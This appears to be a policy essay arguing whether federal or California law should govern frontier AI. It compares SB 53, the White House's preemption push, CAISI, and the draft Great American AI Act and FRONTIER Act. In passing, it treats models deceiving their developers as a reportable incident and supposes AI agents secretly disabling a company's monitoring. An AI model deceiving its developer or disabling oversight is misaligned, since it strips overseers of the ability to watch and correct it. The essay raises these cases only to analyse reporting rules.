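Complying with SB 53 costs companies little, and the law is probably lawful, but a critic can accept both points and still think that Washington, not California, should decide how to regulate frontier AI. On this view, the dangers and the rivalry with China are national, federal agencies have more information and expertise, and most Americans can't vote in California.

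### National security

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A model that can break into power grids threatens every state, and a foreign government that steals a model's weights commits espionage against the whole country.

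The federal government also has information that California lacks. Suppose a developer notices strange traffic on the servers that hold its model weights. An intelligence agency with classified reports on a particular foreign hacking group might recognize the group's methods, but a California official without those reports would not.

According to CSIS, the Trump administration has made winning the AI race, particularly against China, the center of its AI policy. Because so many frontier labs are in the Bay Area, a California law that slowed them would slow much of the country's frontier research, and the legislators who passed it would have no responsibility for defense or diplomacy.

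Events in 2026 strengthened the case for federal involvement, including two federal measures that no state could have carried out. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In early June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government tests of frontier models before release, with the National Security Agency leading the tests of hacking ability. On 12 June, the government used export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a related Anthropic model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

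But states can share responsibility for a national danger. They regulate chemical plants and water systems that terrorists might attack, and they handle much of the emergency response when something goes wrong. If a model disabled hospitals in Fresno, Californians would be hurt first, and Cal OES would coordinate the response. The state has a duty to protect its residents, so it has good reason to want a warning.

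SB 53 can also help the federal government, since Cal OES may forward incident reports to it. Cal OES already oversees the state's cybersecurity center and threat assessment system, so it has some experience with security information. And there is no evidence that publishing a safety framework slows an American lab. The security argument is much stronger against SB 27's limits on research.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 also shows that having secret information does not guarantee that the government will follow a good process. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, takes no position on whether the order was wise. But he points out that the vulnerability apparently caught the government by surprise, and that the government improvised a response with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. He concludes that Congress needs to write a law for such cases.

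### Staff and expertise

Cal OES is a large agency, but very little of it works on AI. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Of these, two positions and $618,000 a year were for SB 53. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations. The cost estimates legislators saw when they considered SB 53 did not include Cal OES's costs because of the late amendments to the bill.

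The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, specializes in evaluating AI. By June 2026 it had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release, according to CSIS. Meta was not on that list. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts CAISI's yearly appropriation at $15 million.

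| | Cal OES | California Department of Justice | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yearly budget | $3 billion | $1.3 billion | $15 million |
| Money for SB 53 | $618,000 | $2.2 million | None |
| Positions for SB 53 | 2 | 8 | None |
| Access to unreleased models | None under SB 53 | Only through an investigation or lawsuit | By agreement with five developers |
| Power over developers | Receives reports | Can sue for penalties | None, because testing is voluntary |

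California's proposed 2026–27 budget would give the two state agencies a combined ten positions and about $2.8 million for SB 53, less than a fifth of CAISI's appropriation.

Cal OES has also struggled with a complex technology project, a new statewide 911 system. It expected to finish the system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, and the agency now expects to finish in 2030. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the new system also lost and misrouted calls when dispatchers began using it. Judging an AI model is very different work, but it also requires an agency to evaluate technical claims from private companies.

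How much this matters depends on what a law requires officials to do. Under SB 53, Cal OES mostly receives documents, passes some on and writes a yearly summary, which two people can probably manage. They could not decide whether an unfinished model was dangerous enough to justify stopping its training. AB 1 would give Cal OES that decision. The bill also provides for a new center of AI expertise, but California would have to compete with the labs for expensive staff.

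Bullock makes the best case for federal competence. Federal agencies have decades of experience writing detailed regulations for complex industries. A state law without such regulations leaves a lot undefined. Illinois, for example, will require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier AI, but nobody has established such standards, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. He argues that Washington should start building its regulatory capacity now, because it cannot do so in days or months when an emergency comes.

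That is a good argument for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without abolishing the state laws. CAISI can test a model whether or not its developer posts a framework for California. Federal capacity also depends on political support. CAISI staff have had to report informally to a White House office, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A small state office that wants to enforce a law may accomplish more than a capable federal agency whose leaders don't want to.

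### Rules from legislators people cannot elect

About 88% of Americans live outside California and cannot vote for its legislators. If those legislators effectively set national AI policy, a Texan who dislikes the policy has no representative in Sacramento to complain to.

The objection is fairly weak against disclosure rules, because a Texan loses nothing when a company posts a safety framework that anyone can read. It is strong against a cap on training, which would also limit the models Texans can use.

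Defenders of state laws reply that Texans do elect members of Congress, who can override California with an ordinary law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to limit state AI laws. But senators who rejected a ban on most state AI laws were not endorsing any particular law. A bill to override California would also usually need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so California's rules could remain the national default even if most Americans preferred something else.

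The accountability argument also creates a problem for people who want to ban state AI laws altogether. If Texans should live under rules made by legislators they elect, they should presumably be free to elect a Texas legislature that regulates AI. Federal rules have the same defect for people abroad, since the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June could not vote for the government that took it away.

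### States as test beds

CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that let Congress see which ideas work before it writes a national law. For example, the strictest frontier bills failed and modest ones passed, which shows what is politically possible.

Experience under the state laws is also useful. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which Congress can now avoid copying. But three states have nearly identical laws, so much of the experience from them will overlap. Illinois's audits will add something new when they start in 2028. States are also poor places to test limits on training, because those limits would affect people in every other state.

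### Three kinds of preemption

"Washington should decide" can mean several things, because Congress can preempt state law in different ways.

- A federal minimum, often called a floor, sets a national rule but lets states require more. The federal minimum wage works this way.
- A federal maximum, or ceiling, sets a national rule and forbids states to require more.
- A moratorium forbids states to regulate and puts no federal rule in place of their laws.

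Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March and Congress has set a seven-day reporting deadline. The table shows the last day to report under the rules in three states. California allows 15 days, New York's law will allow 72 hours, and Texas has no such rule.

| Federal policy | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 16 March | 4 March | No deadline |
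| Minimum standard of 7 days | 8 March | 4 March | 8 March |
| Maximum standard of 7 days | 8 March | 8 March | 8 March |
| Moratorium | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |

The federal minimum standard helps California and Texas without weakening New York's rule. The federal maximum gives developers one reporting deadline but makes New York wait longer for reports. Under the moratorium, developers don't have to report.

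Any of the three options would satisfy someone who only wanted Congress to decide. The security and competence arguments support only the first two, since a moratorium would not get information to federal experts. A maximum is easier to justify when state rules would interfere with one another or with federal policy. Conflicting orders to stop training might do so, but a shorter reporting deadline in New York does not.

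### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress first considered the option with the least protection, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans put into a large budget bill in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models and automated decisions, except laws that made AI easier to use. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general urged Congress to reject the moratorium. Supporters tried to save it by shortening it to five years, but the Senate removed it from the bill in July.

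Republican lawmakers revived the idea in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress did not pass that version either.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. It also called for the legislative recommendations that the White House published in March 2026.

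An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one, because only valid federal law can preempt state law, and a president cannot make such law alone. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after it.

| Action | Can the president order it? | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
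| Declare SB 53 invalid | No | None |
| Have the Justice Department sue California | Yes | A judge decides whether the law stands |
| Withhold federal grants | Only within the limits Congress set for each grant | The law stays in force, but California may lose money |
| Have an agency write a rule that overrides SB 53 | Only if Congress gave the agency that power | The rule could preempt SB 53 if it survived in court |
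| Ask Congress for a new law | Yes | None unless Congress passes it |

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already suggested that the Federal Communications Commission look into whether state AI rules interfered with its work. But Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and a court would probably doubt that the commission could set aside a state law on the safety of AI models.

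The order could still influence states through the threat of lawsuits and lost federal funding. A small state that relied heavily on a federal grant might drop an AI bill even if the threat was legally weak. The order has not deterred California, New York or Illinois from regulating frontier developers.

### The March 2026 recommendations

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard and asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose undue burdens. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) notes that the recommendations are nonbinding. They also cover subjects such as child safety, free speech and jobs.

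The White House wanted to end state regulation of AI development, which would include most of what SB 53 does. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, decide where companies may build data centers, and set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as policing and schools.

Mythos then made the administration more interested in safety, at least for a while. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering a process to ensure that companies released powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". That would have been far stricter than SB 53, but the order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary.

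### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, two days after news of that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covers subjects ranging from schools to mass layoffs. Its main provisions would set federal rules for frontier developers and, in exchange, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

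Parts of the draft copy SB 53 almost word for word, but other parts differ from it considerably.

| Subject | SB 53 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | No minimum revenue | Over $50 million in revenue |
| Quality of safety frameworks | Mostly up to the developer | Commerce Department may set minimum standards |
| Independent audits | None | First within a year of enactment, then every six months |
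| Incidents that hurt nobody | Reportable only if a model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | Reportable in some cases, but deception is not on the list |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Court orders to change conduct | Not in the penalty clause | Available to federal and state attorneys general |
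| Whistleblowers who report lawful but catastrophic dangers | Safety staff protected | Not protected |

The audits would be the biggest improvement. CAISI would license the auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, and the auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it kept its promises. CAISI's authorized budget would rise to $100 million a year. But Bullock sees a serious gap, because the draft does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems an auditor finds.

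The federal draft would also allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a developer skipped a promised safeguard for 90 days, the maximum would be $90 million, while a California court might find a single violation and impose at most $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft could be more lenient in one respect, because the state laws do not clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

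The new definition of an incident would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because it wouldn't require an injury. But the draft would drop deception from the definition. If agents secretly disabled a company's monitoring and did nothing else, California might require a report and the federal government might not.

The revenue minimum would create another gap. A well-funded lab with no customers must report incidents to California today, but the draft would not count it as a frontier developer. If the draft also preempted SB 53, the lab would no longer have to report incidents to anyone.

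### Which state laws the draft would displace

Trahan's office describes SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as "federalized" but lists California's AB 2013, on training data, among the laws the draft would preempt. Roll Call points out that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalized and preempted laws. All four laws would no longer apply, though state attorneys general could enforce the new federal rules and choose to receive the confidential information developers submit.

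The draft would therefore set a federal maximum for safety frameworks, but its effect on training data rules would be much closer to a moratorium. Developers below the frontier would no longer have to publish the training data summaries that AB 2013 requires, and no federal duty would replace that requirement. Voluntary federal standards would partly replace a California law on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video.

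The draft preserves state laws on the use or sale of AI after release, but those activities are hard to separate from development. A state might tell companies not to offer children a chatbot that discusses self-harm. If a company could comply only by retraining the model, it could argue that the law regulates development. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of certain pork, but the Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. Bullock thinks the draft would also displace parts of Texas and Colorado law, and possibly several child safety laws.

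Laws that states have not passed yet may matter more. The draft would almost certainly block SB 27's limits on research and AB 1's power to suspend training, though an order to stop using a model already on sale might survive. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because states could not respond to new dangers for three years.

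The preemption would expire after three years while the federal rules continued. Those rules would then be a minimum that states could exceed, unless Congress extended the preemption. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a three-year moratorium on new state taxes on internet access, but Congress repeatedly extended it and made it permanent in 2016.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill takes the frontier rules out of the larger draft and puts them in separate legislation (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). According to the sponsors' summary, it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The larger draft remained a discussion document.

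### Who has changed position

Several of the main participants have moved since 2023, some more than once.

| Who | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Dismissed most security concerns about frontier AI in 2025 | Supports voluntary testing and has restricted a model, but still opposes state rules on development |
| Obernolte | Supported the 2025 moratorium | Supports federal disclosure and audits |
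| Trahan | Supported more oversight of AI | Also accepted temporary preemption of state laws in the June draft |
| OpenAI | Called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, then asked California to accept federal compliance in 2025 | Supports matching state laws as a route to a federal standard |
| Anthropic | Preferred federal rules but backed SB 53 because Congress had not acted | Wants mandatory testing and government power to block releases |
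| Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but left room for a narrower state law | Promotes stricter California rules as a national model |

Other companies have been less consistent or less open. Microsoft has called for legal limits on dangerous capabilities, while Meta set up a political fund to oppose AI regulation. Google took no public position on SB 53. xAI agreed to federal testing but has sued three states over AI laws.

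Most safety groups want federal rules but oppose the June draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said states had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

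Bullock thinks an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly displaced only the three frontier laws and replaced them with equivalent federal duties. Newsom has similarly said that California should align with federal standards but keep requirements as strict as SB 53's. These groups therefore disagree less about whether Washington should act than about what states should give up if it does.

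The White House is the harder side to satisfy. When the House draft bill appeared, the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### After the November 2026 elections

Congress did little to regulate AI before the elections. By September more members had become willing to do so, but McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that it might take them a long time. Late that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before November concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

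Democrats then won control of both houses, starting in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) argue in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Democrats toward lighter rules.

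Democrats also have bargaining power, because Republicans can no longer pass a moratorium without their votes. Each party can block what the other wants most, so the most likely federal law is a trade of safety rules for limited preemption, though Congress may well pass nothing. Obernolte and Trahan proposed roughly such a trade, but they would probably have to narrow the preemption to win over more Democrats and keep the rules light enough for Trump to sign.

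Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The bill introduced in July expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. California's legislators will be considering AB 1 and SB 27 at the same time. If Congress adopted the three-year preemption in 2027, it would last until 2030 and could void much of either bill soon after Governor-elect Becerra signed it.
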